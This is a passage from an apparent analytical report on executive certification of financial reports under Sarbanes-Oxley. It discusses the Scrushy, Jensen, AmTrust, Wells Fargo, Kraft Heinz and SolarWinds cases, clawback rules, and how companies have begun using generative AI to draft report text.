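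| Claim over a share offering, Section 11 | Investors who bought the shares | No guilty intent, though reasonable care is a defence | Damages |
| Clawback, Section 304 | SEC | Nothing, if there was misconduct at the company | A year's bonuses and share profits |
| Clawback, stock-exchange rules | The company | Nothing | Bonuses that the correct figures would not have earned |

### The trial of Richard Scrushy

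The first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley was Richard Scrushy, who founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. The company had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reports that five of them were former finance chiefs and that all five testified against Scrushy. Some participants told investigators that they met each quarter to work out how much false profit the company needed to match its forecasts.

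In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts. His lawyers had argued that the finance chiefs ran the fraud and hid it from him. The prosecution's main witnesses had admitted to fraud themselves, which gave the jury a reason to doubt them. Observers also thought Scrushy was helped by being tried in Birmingham, where he was well known for his generosity.

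The certification charge carried up to 20 years in prison, but it did not make the case easier to prove. Timothy Hoeffner, a securities litigator quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, called it "just another variation" on the charge that the chief executive had committed fraud. If the jurors had decided Scrushy knew about the fraud, they would probably have convicted him of false certification too. His signature showed that he vouched for the accounts, but not that he knew they were false. Another lawyer suggested that prosecutors bring fewer charges next time, since the jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form.

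Scrushy still faced a civil case, in which the SEC only has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true. He settled for $81 million, and a court barred him for life from serving as an officer or director of a public company, as the SEC (2007) announced. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Medical Device Daily reported that he would get credit for $71.5 million he had already paid or forfeited in related cases, leaving about $9.5 million to pay. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs who admitted taking part, got 27 months in prison and had to pay at least $6.9 million, according to Accounting Today's *Former HealthSouth CFO to Pay $6.9M for Role*.

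No one seems to have published a count of prosecutions under Section 906, so it is hard to say how unusual this outcome was. One acquittal is weak evidence that the section doesn't work, but it does illustrate a difficulty in any large company, where a chief executive can plausibly say that the people who prepared the accounts deceived him.

The law-review comment *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002* (2003) called the two certifications redundant and proposed a single one, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as knowing signers. Prosecutors would then have a case against an officer who ignored an obvious warning, even if they could not prove that the officer knew the report was false. But jurors would have to judge how obvious the warning was after learning about the fraud, when most warnings look more obvious, and this is a serious drawback when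 the penalty is prison.

### Signing without a basis

In 2011 the SEC sued Peter Jensen, the founder of the water-treatment company Basin Water, and Thomas Tekulve, its former finance chief, alleging that they had inflated revenue and certified false reports. The company had restated its 2006 and 2007 accounts after both men left. *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016), decided on appeal by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is the main ruling on what an officer must do before signing.

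One of the disputed sales resembles the distributor's order at Halvery Pumps. Thermax emailed Jensen an offer to buy two water-softening units on condition that Venezuela's state oil company first placed an order with Thermax. Thermax's representative testified that Jensen accepted the condition by phone, but Jensen testified that he refused it. The $860,320 purchase order left out the condition but included a statement that Basin's terms would reflect those of the Venezuelan order. Basin recorded $642,000 of revenue from the deal over the next four quarters.

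The trial judge believed Jensen and found for both men on every claim that went to trial. The judge had dismissed the claim of false certification before the trial, reasoning that an officer could break Rule 13a-14, the SEC's certification rule, only by failing to sign the certification. The appeals court disagreed and held that an officer who certifies a report needs a "sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate".

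The certification of content covers only what the officer knows, which seems to favour officers who ask no questions. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading, observing that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant". Ignorance alone therefore does not protect an officer who signs, at least in the western states and in cases brought by the SEC.

The court did not decide how blameworthy an officer must be to be liable. The majority noted that another appeals court had not required scienter under a related rule about accounting records. Judge Bea agreed with the outcome but would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. He relied on the ordinary meaning of "false" and on the SEC's 2002 release, which listed several ways to hold an officer liable for a false certification. As he read them, each depended on what the officer knew or recklessly ignored. Recklessness is a demanding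 standard in securities law. It means an "extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading investors, and the person must have known of the danger or it must have been too obvious to miss.

Suppose Halvery's finance chief had signed after reading a one-page summary of the forms, and the compiler had left out the exception about returned pumps. Under Judge Bea's standard, the finance chief would almost certainly be safe unless something else had pointed to the problem. If the SEC did not have to prove recklessness, the case might depend on whether a one-page summary is a sufficient basis for signing. Officers still have no clear answer. The law firm Pillsbury concluded in *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* that the court had raised the stakes for officers, and that later cases would have to determine by how much.

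The ruling also did not establish that Jensen and Tekulve had done anything wrong. The appeals court sent the case back because the SEC was entitled to a jury, which might have believed Thermax's representative instead.

### When investors sue

Investors who sue an officer for fraud under Section 10(b) have to show scienter, and appeals courts have refused to infer it from a mistaken certification alone. The top two officers of every public company certify its reports, so if a wrong certification proved guilty intent, every material restatement would make them guilty of fraud. Investors need further evidence, such as an email warning the officer about the figures.

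Some investors have tried claims that do not require guilty intent. AmTrust, a large insurer, restated five years of results in April 2017. It had recorded most of the revenue from certain extended warranties when it sold them, instead of over the life of the contracts. It had also recorded some staff bonuses in the year it paid them, rather than when the staff earned them. These and smaller errors had overstated 2015 net income by about 11.6%. The SEC had previously told a warranty company to stop recording revenue at the time of sale, and AmTrust resumed the practice after buying that company.

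Investors sued under several laws, including Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements in the documents for a share offering. They argued that both the accounts and the officers' certifications were false. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in August 2023 and amended its opinion in October 2024. In the amended opinion, *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. AmTrust* (2024), often called *New England Carpenters v. DeCarlo*, the court allowed the Section 11 claims about the accounts to proceed, including those against the chief executive and finance chief. It upheld the dismissal of the claims about the certifications.

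They reasoned that the certifications were opinions. The officers certified the accounts "based on" their knowledge, and their statements about internal controls were judgements. An investor can still sue over an opinion if the speaker did not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading. For example, a reasonable investor would expect the officer to have made some meaningful inquiry before giving it.

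The investors in AmTrust could not meet any of these conditions. The restatement showed that the officers had been wrong, but not that they had disbelieved what they certified. Apart from the error itself, the complaint contained no facts showing that the officers had failed to inquire. Such facts are hard for outsiders to obtain because the evidence of what an officer did before signing is inside the company. Investors usually can't demand that evidence until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

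The investors also mentioned that the certifications contained statements of fact, but they did not develop the point, and the court treated it as abandoned. It may have been their most promising argument in principle. "I have reviewed this report" is a statement of fact, and it would be false if the officer had never opened the report. Investors would still have to find out that the officer hadn't opened it and show that this was material.

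The 2024 amendment concerned AmTrust's outside auditor and left the ruling on certifications in place. According to the law firm Cahill Gordon (2025), the court had first upheld the dismissal of the fraud claims against the auditor, but on rehearing it held that misstatements in an audit opinion can be material enough to support such a claim.

*Jensen* and *DeCarlo* are fairly easy to reconcile, though they seem to point in opposite directions. The SEC can investigate how an officer prepared to sign and, under *Jensen*, can act if the officer had no sufficient basis for signing. Private investors may be able to make a similar argument under *DeCarlo*, but they need facts at the outset that they rarely have. The officer's best defence against either is a record of real inquiry. The law firm BCLP said in *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023) that the Second Circuit's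 ruling should give officers some comfort, but it advised companies to keep documenting their procedures and to think about how they record the resolution of warnings, since a court can order them to hand over emails.

### Paying back bonuses without personal fault

Section 304 applies when a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay the company all bonuses and other incentive or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published the wrong report, plus any profit they made from selling its shares in that time.

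Congress did not specify whose misconduct triggers repayment. The trial judge in *Jensen* thought the officers themselves had to have committed misconduct. The Ninth Circuit held that misconduct by the company is enough, and most trial courts that had considered the question agreed. One proposed version of the House bill would have covered only officers and directors who had engaged in misconduct, so Congress evidently could have written that limit but left it out. The court also saw repayment as a way to stop officers from profiting from wrong accounts, rather than as a punishment.

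The judges did not define misconduct, though Judge Bea would have required an intentional violation of a law or standard by an employee in the course of their job. Under that definition, an honest accounting error does not trigger Section 304, but a regional manager's deliberate falsification does, even if the CEO and CFO knew nothing about it. He connected the definition to the certification of controls, since the officers lose money if the procedures they vouched for fail to catch intentional wrongdoing.

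The newer stock-exchange rules apply even without misconduct. In 2022 the SEC ordered the exchanges to write them, and they took effect in 2023. When a listed company has to restate its accounts, it must recover the incentive pay that its executive officers received over the previous three years because of the wrong figures. The rules cover more executives than Section 304 but recover only the excess pay. Boards can also take back pay for other reasons, as Wells Fargo's board did with its chief executive after a sales scandal.

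Suppose Halvery paid its finance chief a $400,000 bonus for a year's profit, and the correct profit would have earned $300,000. The finance chief also made $150,000 by selling shares within the 12 months. Under the exchange rules, Halvery must recover $100,000 even if the error was an honest one. If a division president had falsified the sales, the SEC could demand the whole $550,000 under Section 304. (The finance chief would not normally have to repay the same money twice.)

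The usual objection to liability without fault is that it deters able people from signing. Even a careful finance chief cannot check every transaction, and so cannot eliminate the risk. Executives with the best alternatives may take other jobs or demand higher pay, and those who stay may spend too much time compiling records to protect themselves.

The strength of this objection depends on the penalty. If a finance chief has a 2% chance each year of losing $550,000 because of somebody else's misconduct, the expected loss is $11,000 a year, which a company can offset with a small raise. (The 2% is invented, and a person who dislikes risk would want more than $11,000.) It would be much harder to compensate somebody for a 2% chance of going to prison or losing their career over another person's fraud. Present law roughly follows this difference, since it requires knowledge for prison but not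 for repaying a bonus. The law is unsettled for the SEC's action for false certification. Because a lifetime ban can cost an officer far more than a year's bonus, there is a good case for Judge Bea's requirement of at least recklessness.

The objection that clawbacks deter capable executives is weakest for the exchange rules, because officers return only the pay they would not have received under the correct figures. It rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and there seems to be no direct evidence on how many capable executives have turned down these jobs because of clawbacks.

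### The penalty for an early warning

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that companies that had admitted to weak controls before a restatement fared no better afterwards, and often worse, than those that had claimed their controls were effective. If the law encouraged candour, the companies that admitted to weak controls should have fared better.

Of the 659 restating companies in this study, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand. The researchers compared how often these companies and the others faced SEC enforcement or a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many investors), replaced their chief executive or finance chief within a year, or changed their auditor. They adjusted for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how far the share price moved when the company announced the restatement.

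The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release on the study, gives these differences:

| Consequence after the restatement | How much more likely at companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action | 5 to 10% |
| Replacement of the chief executive or finance chief | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

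It is unclear from the release whether these are percentage points or proportional increases, and the two could be very different. In the paper's abstract, Rice and colleagues describe the evidence on SEC sanctions as weaker than the rest. The largest difference is in executives' jobs, which is probably what an executive would think about first.

The researchers separately checked the cases with evidence of intentional misstatement and still found no sign that concealment brought heavier penalties, even though one might expect the SEC to be keenest to punish a company that lied about both its accounts and its controls.

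Their explanation is that a disclosed weakness makes it hard for managers to plead ignorance later. Weber told the UConn School of Business that the SEC can pursue a company much more easily if its top managers admitted a problem early than if they say it surprised them. An early admission also helps investors who sue for fraud, because they have to prove intent. This explanation fits the data, but managers can know that controls are weak without knowing that a particular figure is false. An officer could also cite the disclosure as a sign of honesty.

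Boards may have replaced executives for poor controls rather than for admitting them, since the companies that reported weaknesses may have had worse controls in ways that the size and length of the misstatement don't capture. Boards that had already been warned may also have been less patient when the restatement came. The study can't fully separate these explanations because companies chose whether to report weaknesses.

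Like Rice and Weber's earlier study, it also includes only companies that restated, so it misses any executives whose candour led to repairs that prevented a restatement. To see what this does to the incentive, compare an executive's chance of losing the job under each choice:

chance of job loss = chance of a restatement × chance of job loss after a restatement

Suppose an executive who stays silent about a weakness has a 20% chance of a restatement and, if one occurs, a 40% chance of losing the job, for an overall chance of 8%. Suppose also that reporting the weakness raises the chance of losing the job after a restatement by 20 percentage points, to 60%. Reporting is then safer only if it leads to repairs that cut the chance of a restatement by more than a third, to below about 13%. If reporting instead raises the 40% chance by a fifth, to 48%, the chance of a restatement has to fall below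 about 17%.

The starting figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the immediate harm from announcing bad news. But it suggests that the penalty need not discourage a company that will fix its controls. The penalty is a stronger deterrent to an executive who doubts the repairs will work or expects to leave before any restatement.

An executive who conceals a known weakness also risks SEC action, which the averages may not show. In *Study: Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), Dan Goelzer, a lawyer at Baker & McKenzie, advised companies not to use the findings as a guide to disclosure. If the SEC found evidence that a company had deliberately hidden a weakness, he thought it would quite likely act against the people who made the decision or knew about it. Rice and colleagues could not observe most of this risk directly, because outsiders usually could not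 tell a company that had missed its weaknesses from one that had hidden them.

A cynical executive is therefore safest not finding the weakness. That executive has nothing to conceal and can honestly say that the restatement came as a surprise, so more penalties for concealment would not help. The duty in *Jensen* to have a sufficient basis for signing addresses this problem more directly, but only if the SEC is willing to bring cases against officers who failed to look.

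### Enforcement since 2025

The SEC has recently moved away from such cases. *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, reviews the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The SEC brought 19 cases over financial reporting and disclosure between October 2024 and the change of administration in January 2025. Jones Day counted only seven against public companies or their executives in the rest of the year, and the SEC alleged intentional deception in all of them. Six were fraud cases that required proof of fraudulent intent, and in the seventh the SEC accused a former finance chief of knowingly falsifying accounting records.

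Jones Day expects the SEC to bring fewer cases over weak controls and unintentional disclosure errors, and to focus more on individual wrongdoers. It also expects smaller penalties for companies, because the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has long argued that such penalties hurt shareholders and deter little. The firm cautions against reading too much into seven cases, since enforcement often dips when administrations change and many of the agency's staff had left.

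False certification appears in these cases mainly as an addition to other charges. On January 14, 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the former finance chief of a pharmaceutical company settled charges of fraud, falsifying records and violating Rule 13a-14. The SEC alleged that the company had earned a material share of its revenue from illegal veterinary prescriptions and had disguised the arrangement in its records. The finance chief accepted a ban from serving as an officer or director, without admitting or denying the allegations. In the March 2025 case, the SEC accused the former finance chief of a cannabis company of disguising a $4.2 million payment that the company soon returned, and of lying to the auditor. The charges that Jones Day lists in that case do not include false certification.

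No complete count of the SEC's certification charges seems to exist, so these examples can't show how often the agency brings them. The examples fit Hoeffner's comment about Scrushy's trial that the certification charge mostly repeats an accusation of fraud.

The SEC is now less likely than it was in 2024 to act against an officer for certifying a wrong report in good faith. Stock-exchange rules still require the company to recover excess bonuses, and investors can still sue over a share offering without proving intent. The SEC is also less likely than before to act against an officer who signed without checking, unless the warning signs were obvious enough to support a charge of recklessness.

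## What happens to the employees who signed lower down?

An employee who signs a false sub-certification does not breach Section 302 or 906, which bind only the two certifying officers. To act on the false signature, the SEC has to bring a different charge against the employee, such as fraud, helping the company file a false report, or misleading its accountants. It has accused senior employees who signed sub-certifications at Wells Fargo, Kraft Heinz and SolarWinds. Wells Fargo is the most informative case because the SEC acted against both the employee who signed and the chief executive who relied on her.

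### The cross-sell metric at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, ran its branches through its biggest division, the Community Bank. Every quarter it told investors how many products the division's average household had, which it called the cross-sell metric. The bank said in its reports that the metric counted products customers "used", and that selling more of them to each household was key to growth.

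The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against Carrie Tolstedt, who led the Community Bank from 2007 until July 2016, describes a different business, in which sales targets pushed bankers to open accounts that customers did not need or had not agreed to. Some bankers forged signatures, or changed customers' phone numbers so the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys. The division based each year's targets on the previous year's sales, including the fake ones, which increased the pressure to cheat.

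An account stayed in the metric until the bank closed it. The bank usually closed an unfunded checking account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could remain for up to four years, and debit cards were the largest category. Suppose 100 households use 500 products, and bankers then issue each household a card that nobody uses. The metric rises from 5 to 6. If the bankers stop, the old cards gradually drop out and the metric falls, even though customers are using as much as before.

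Something like this began in late 2013, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Wells Fargo had fired about 30 employees for sales misconduct. Bankers grew cautious and sales fell. The metric had risen for years, but it stayed at 6.17 in the second quarter of 2014 and fell to 6.15 in the third. At an investor conference in May 2014, an analyst asked Tolstedt about the slowdown, and she talked about customers closing savings certificates and refinancing home loans. She did not mention the crackdown on misconduct, although she had discussed its effect with colleagues.

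By January 2016 her staff had calculated a version of the metric that counted only products in active use. For the third quarter of 2015 it was 5.17, about 16% below the published figure of 6.13. The gap contradicts the claim that the metric counted products customers used, though it does not measure fraud, since a customer can request a card and never use it. Wells Fargo did not publish the new version. In August 2016 it made a different change, excluding households without a checking account, which raised the February 2016 figure from 6.09 to 6.28.

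### What Tolstedt signed

Each quarter, the Community Bank's controller's office sent Tolstedt the draft report with an outline of the parts that concerned her and what had changed. According to the SEC, she read those parts closely and asked questions. She then signed a statement to the chief executive and chief financial officer that, to her knowledge, neither the information from her division nor the draft report contained any material untruth or misleading omission. She also acknowledged in writing that the two officers were relying on her.

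This procedure avoided many of the faults that lawyers find in sub-certification. The signer ran the division that produced the number, she had guidance on what to read, and the form explained what "material" meant. According to the SEC, it failed because she signed despite knowing what was wrong with the metric. She also had a financial interest in the share price and sold more than $11.8 million of Wells Fargo stock in November 2014.

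A more specific form might have made this harder. The passages the SEC quotes are general statements of accuracy, worded much like Section 302. If the form had asked how many of the counted products customers had used in the past six months, Tolstedt would have had to give the number, invent one or refuse to answer.

The complaint lists nine misleading sub-certifications between August 2014 and August 2016. She signed the last one around August 3, 2016, a few days after she was due to step down as head of the division. The SEC alleged that she "knew, or was reckless in not knowing" that the reports were misleading, and charged her with fraud and with aiding the company's own violations. The case also included her statements at investor conferences, so it is unclear whether the SEC would have sued over the sub-certifications alone.

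On May 30, 2023, the SEC (2023) announced a settlement, subject to court approval. Tolstedt agreed to pay a $3 million penalty, repay about $1.9 million in gains and interest, and accept a permanent ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. She neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### The chief executive who relied on her

John Stumpf, the chief executive, certified the same reports. The SEC (2020) settled with him in November 2020, on the day it sued Tolstedt. Its order covers five reports, from the second quarter of 2015 to the second quarter of 2016. For each of them he had sub-certifications from Tolstedt and others. The SEC found his reliance on such assurances "unreasonable", because he had received a series of warnings:

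- In May 2015, Los Angeles sued the bank over accounts that its employees had opened without customers' consent. The head of the board's risk committee had already complained to Stumpf that Tolstedt was playing down the problem, and did so again that month.
- In June, the bank's main regulator told him that management's oversight of sales practices was weak.
- In October, outside consultants advised the board to reward bankers more for accounts that customers used than for the number sold.
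- In December, two directors recommended replacing Tolstedt.
- In January 2016, Tolstedt's team showed him the figure of 5.17.

After the risk committee complained a second time, Stumpf took the misconduct problem away from Tolstedt and gave it to the chief risk officer. But in August 2015 he accepted Tolstedt's word that the quarterly report was accurate, although its accuracy depended on that problem.

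Some facts in the order count in his favour. Leaders of the Community Bank had told him that the employees they fired, about 1% a year, had acted on their own. He had pressed Tolstedt's team to find out how many products bankers had opened without customers' knowledge, and his questions about idle accounts helped prompt the new calculation. But after seeing that calculation, he certified three more reports containing a misleading metric. By then top executives had the information that a sub-certification is supposed to give them, and they did not use it.

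The SEC accused Tolstedt of acting knowingly or recklessly, but said only that Stumpf should have known, which is negligence. It charged him under two provisions of the Securities Act that do not require guilty intent. Radical Compliance's *SEC Charges Wells Fargo Execs*, a commentary on the case, calls Stumpf's false certification a violation of Sarbanes-Oxley, but the SEC's order does not charge him under that Act or the agency's certification rule.

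Stumpf paid a $2.5 million penalty, slightly less than Tolstedt's, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC did not ban him from running a public company. He had already given up about $41 million in unvested shares, and the board had taken back about $28 million more. According to Radical Compliance, a bank regulator had also fined him $17.5 million and banned him from the industry.

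The SEC's case against Tolstedt starts a year earlier than its case against Stumpf, but this may have more to do with time limits than with what either of them knew. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that her signature protected him until the warnings accumulated. The SEC normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and Tolstedt had agreed to pause that period from May 20, 2019, exactly five years after the investor conference with which the SEC's claims begin.

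The lawyers' blog Cooley PubCo took the case to mean that officers must question sub-certifications when there are clear warning signs. Under that modest duty, Stumpf did not have to find the fake accounts himself, but he needed a better reason to believe the metric than the signature of someone whose reports on the same subject his board did not trust.

### A procurement chief at Kraft Heinz

The food company Kraft Heinz promised investors large cost savings after the 2015 merger that created it. Klaus Hofmann ran the division that bought its ingredients and packaging. The SEC (2021) alleged in its complaint against him that his staff disguised the terms of supplier contracts so that the company could record savings too early.

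In one deal, a packaging supplier offered Kraft Heinz $3.5 million upfront for a new three-year contract. Under accounting rules, the company had to spread such a payment over the three years, at about $1.2 million a year, but it could record a rebate on goods already bought that year all at once. In 2015 Hofmann presented a planning document which said that, unless the two sides could "align on wording", the company could record only a third of the benefit that year. He signed the final contract, which described the money as payment for purchases made in 2015. Two years later, a sugar supplier paid Kraft Heinz $2 million that it was to recover through higher prices, so the saving the company recorded did not exist.

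The SEC counted about 59 such transactions, which made costs look about $50 million lower than they were. When Kraft Heinz restated its accounts in June 2019, it corrected $208 million of savings from 295 transactions, so the disguised contracts explain only part of the restatement.

Hofmann sub-certified his division's financial statements for the first three quarters of 2018, and Kraft Heinz relied on his signature when it made statements to its auditors. A false sub-certification can therefore mislead people outside the certification chain, including the auditors who are supposed to check it.

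The SEC accused Hofmann only of negligence, saying that he "should have known" about the improper accounting. But it also said that in another deal he had emailed a superior about the "story" that procurement staff would tell the company's global controller, which suggests more than negligence. Negligence is easier to prove and easier for a settling defendant to accept, so the state of mind alleged in a settled case may reflect bargaining as well as the facts. The same caution applies to Stumpf's case.

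The SEC (2021) announced that Hofmann had agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director. His superior, chief operating officer Eduardo Pelleissone, paid $300,000, and the company paid $62 million. None of them admitted or denied wrongdoing. The SEC said that Pelleissone had pressed the division for unrealistic savings despite numerous warning signs, and had then improperly approved the financial statements as a member of the disclosure committee. It announced no charges that day against the chief executive or finance chief.

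Hofmann's case matters more than Tolstedt's to anyone who sub-certifies a passage drafted by AI. That person seldom knows of an error, so a charge based on knowledge would usually fail. A negligence charge would depend on whether they missed warnings that a careful person would have followed up. Writing "to my knowledge" on the form helps an honest signer against a charge based on knowledge, but it may not help one who ignored obvious signs of error.

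### The security chief at SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its main product, Orion, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown.

The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Brown signed sub-certifications that the company's internal controls for cybersecurity were adequate, and that executives relied on them for the periodic reports. Yet in an internal presentation in October 2018, he had written that the current state of security "leaves us in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets". Two presentations he helped prepare in 2020 described "significant deficiencies" in the controls over who could access the company's systems. If he vouched for the same controls without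 mentioning these problems, it is hard to see how both the sub-certifications and the presentations could be right.

The sub-certifications were a small part of the SEC's case, which focused on what SolarWinds and Brown had told the public. On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, by the lawyers Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, explains that he held that the law on "internal accounting controls" covers only financial accounting, not cybersecurity. He also found that two misclassified incidents did not show that the company's disclosure controls were defective. If other courts agree, the SEC will have fewer ways to act against employees who vouch for controls outside financial accounting.

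Only the fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website survived. The statement described strict limits on access and a policy requiring complex passwords. The SEC alleged that employees had access to far more than they needed, and that a researcher had warned the company that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. Because the claim concerned the website, the outcome of a trial would not have depended on what a security chief owes the people who rely on a sub-certification.

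The trial never took place. The two sides had reached a settlement in principle by July 2025, and the SEC dropped the case against both defendants on November 20, 2025. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, the agency said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion", and it cannot bring the charges again. Brown said he had done nothing wrong. The dismissal does not show whether he was right, because an agency can drop a case for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

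Thirty current and former security chiefs had filed a brief against the lawsuit. They warned that if the SEC could use candid internal assessments as evidence of fraud, employees would stop writing them. According to Downes and colleagues, Judge Engelmayer saw a contradiction in the SEC's case, because the SEC accused Brown of hiding risks from senior managers but based other claims on evidence that he had repeatedly warned them.

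An employee who writes frank warnings may fare worse than one who keeps quiet, just as a company may fare worse for admitting weak controls before a restatement. The warnings are most dangerous to an employee who then signs a clean form, because the form contradicts them. If the employee repeats the warnings on the form as exceptions, the record is consistent and the risk passes to the officer, who has to deal with the exceptions or explain why not.

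### What the three cases have in common

| | Tolstedt, Wells Fargo | Hofmann, Kraft Heinz | Brown, SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Head of the largest division | Head of procurement | Vice president and head of security |
| State of mind the SEC alleged | Knew or was reckless | Should have known | Knew that public statements were false |
| Result for the sub-certifier | $3 million penalty, permanent ban | $100,000 penalty, five-year ban | SEC dropped the case |
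| Result for the people above | Chief executive paid $2.5 million | Chief operating officer paid $300,000 | SEC charged no other individual in the case |

All three sub-certifiers were senior. Tolstedt reported directly to the chief executive for most of the period, and Hofmann reported to the chief operating officer. None was a plant accountant or tax manager who had signed for one small part of the report. Many early sub-certifiers worried about their liability. These cases give ordinary signers little reason to expect an SEC lawsuit, though an employer can still dismiss them.

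The SEC also alleged in each case that the sub-certifier had received complaints, emails or presentations about the problem before signing. And it accused each person of something besides signing a form. Tolstedt and Brown had made public statements, and Hofmann had approved the contracts.

Three cases are too few to estimate anyone's risk, and they are not a complete list. The SEC chose them, presumably for the size of the harm and the quality of the documents. They would not include a sub-certifier who reported a problem and got it fixed, or one whose lie nobody discovered. Two of the three cases ended in settlements and the SEC abandoned the third, so no jury tested the allegations.

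### Responsibility or blame?

Defenders of sub-certification say it gives responsibility to the people who know the facts. If they are right, we would expect a signer who knew of a problem to face a heavier charge than an officer whom that signer deceived, and the officer might face none. Sceptics say it lets executives push blame onto their subordinates. In that case, we would expect the subordinate to be punished while a superior who ought to have asked more questions goes free.

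The Wells Fargo case mostly supports the defenders. The SEC brought the more serious charge against Tolstedt, who according to the agency knew more, but it also charged Stumpf despite her signature. Her signature may still have helped him, because an officer with written assurances from senior staff can more easily argue that he was careless rather than dishonest. At Kraft Heinz, the superior paid three times as much as the sub-certifier, which is hard to reconcile with blame moving downward, although only the sub-certifier received a ban.

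SolarWinds fits the sceptics' account better. The SEC sued the security chief but none of the executives who had relied on his sub-certifications. But it also accused him of personally misleading the public, so his signature was probably not the main reason it sued only him.

The SEC's cases also leave out the blame that companies assign internally. According to the SEC, Wells Fargo fired more than 5,300 employees for breaches of sales ethics between 2011 and 2016, but rarely changed the targets and incentives behind those breaches. Some of these people had forged signatures and deserved to lose their jobs. Still, branch employees were blamed years before the head of the division, and sub-certifications played no part in that. Tolstedt's nine signed statements had the opposite effect, because they tied an executive who had never opened a fake account to a number that fake accounts had inflated.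 They also made it harder for her to say that someone else was responsible for the company's reports.

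## How is AI already used to draft reports that executives certify?

Tolstedt, Hofmann and Brown signed for information that people had prepared. At some companies, generative AI now writes the first draft of passages in the report, and employees edit it. As a result, some of the employees whom officers rely on now vouch for text that they didn't draft themselves.

### What companies report

Mark Maurer's *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here's Why That Matters* (Wall Street Journal, October 2025) describes how ON Semiconductor, which makes chip components, uses AI to draft management's discussion and analysis, the part of the report that explains the results. The company used to ask the AI for one paragraph at a time. Its finance chief, Thad Trent, said it was now getting to the point of asking for a whole section, and that its regulatory-reporting manager edited the drafts less and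 less. AI also helped staff find information for journal entries, the individual records that add up to the accounts. The time from closing the books to reporting results had fallen from ten days to about eight, and Trent wanted to reach six within a year.

Less editing may mean the drafts have improved, or that the editor trusts them more. Maurer's article doesn't count the corrections or the missed errors, so Trent's account is good evidence that the company uses AI but weak evidence that the drafts are accurate.

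Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a business-technology company, had not yet started using AI to draft its financial statements. Its finance chief, Marie Myers, told Maurer that it was preparing to have AI produce a first draft, possibly for the quarter ending in January 2026. She hoped AI would one day write both the financial and the non-financial parts of its SEC filings, with people still checking them. Two later accounts described HPE as further along. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025), published three days after Maurer's article, said both companies were already generating first drafts of their filings with AI. KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026), a law firm's overview from February, said HPE was piloting the system. Both relied on Maurer's article, and neither confirms that HPE has filed a report drafted this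 way.

In an impromptu poll at an event for finance executives in April 2025, 28% said they used generative AI to help prepare external reports, another 16% said they used it extensively, and 57% said they did not use it at all.

The broadest figures come from Britain, where the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the accounting and audit regulator, commissioned a study from Lancaster University. The researchers interviewed 39 people and received 103 survey responses between February and April 2026. The FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* reports that 39% of organisations use generative AI in corporate reporting, 31% are piloting it and 18% are considering it within a year. A year earlier, *Your Precocious Intern*, by the reporting adviser Falcon Windsor and the technology company Insig AI, drew on research with 40 British companies and concluded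 that the technology was not yet used in any meaningful way to prepare reports. The two studies had different samples, so they don't measure growth precisely, but they suggest that it was fast.

The FRC nevertheless describes adoption as controlled and uneven, and slower for text that needs judgement, such as forecasts and explanations of performance. In the survey, 61% said they used generative AI to draft narrative sections. The FRC does not say clearly whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those using or piloting the technology. If it is the latter, the share of all respondents is about 43%. Interviewees described modest tasks, such as updating last year's text and putting charts into words.

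Senior staff reported significantly less AI drafting than junior staff, and the FRC suggests that managers may not see the early drafts. This could matter more to a certifying officer than the overall rate of use, because an officer who does not know that AI wrote a passage has no reason to ask how anyone checked it. Some of the use may also be unofficial. In the FRC's survey, 24% of generative AI users said they used public AI tools, though 91% had tools their company provided. Chiu (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting*, points out that employees often use AI even where the company has not made it part of its procedures. Only 44% of companies in the FRC's survey required human oversight.

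### What detectors find in the reports

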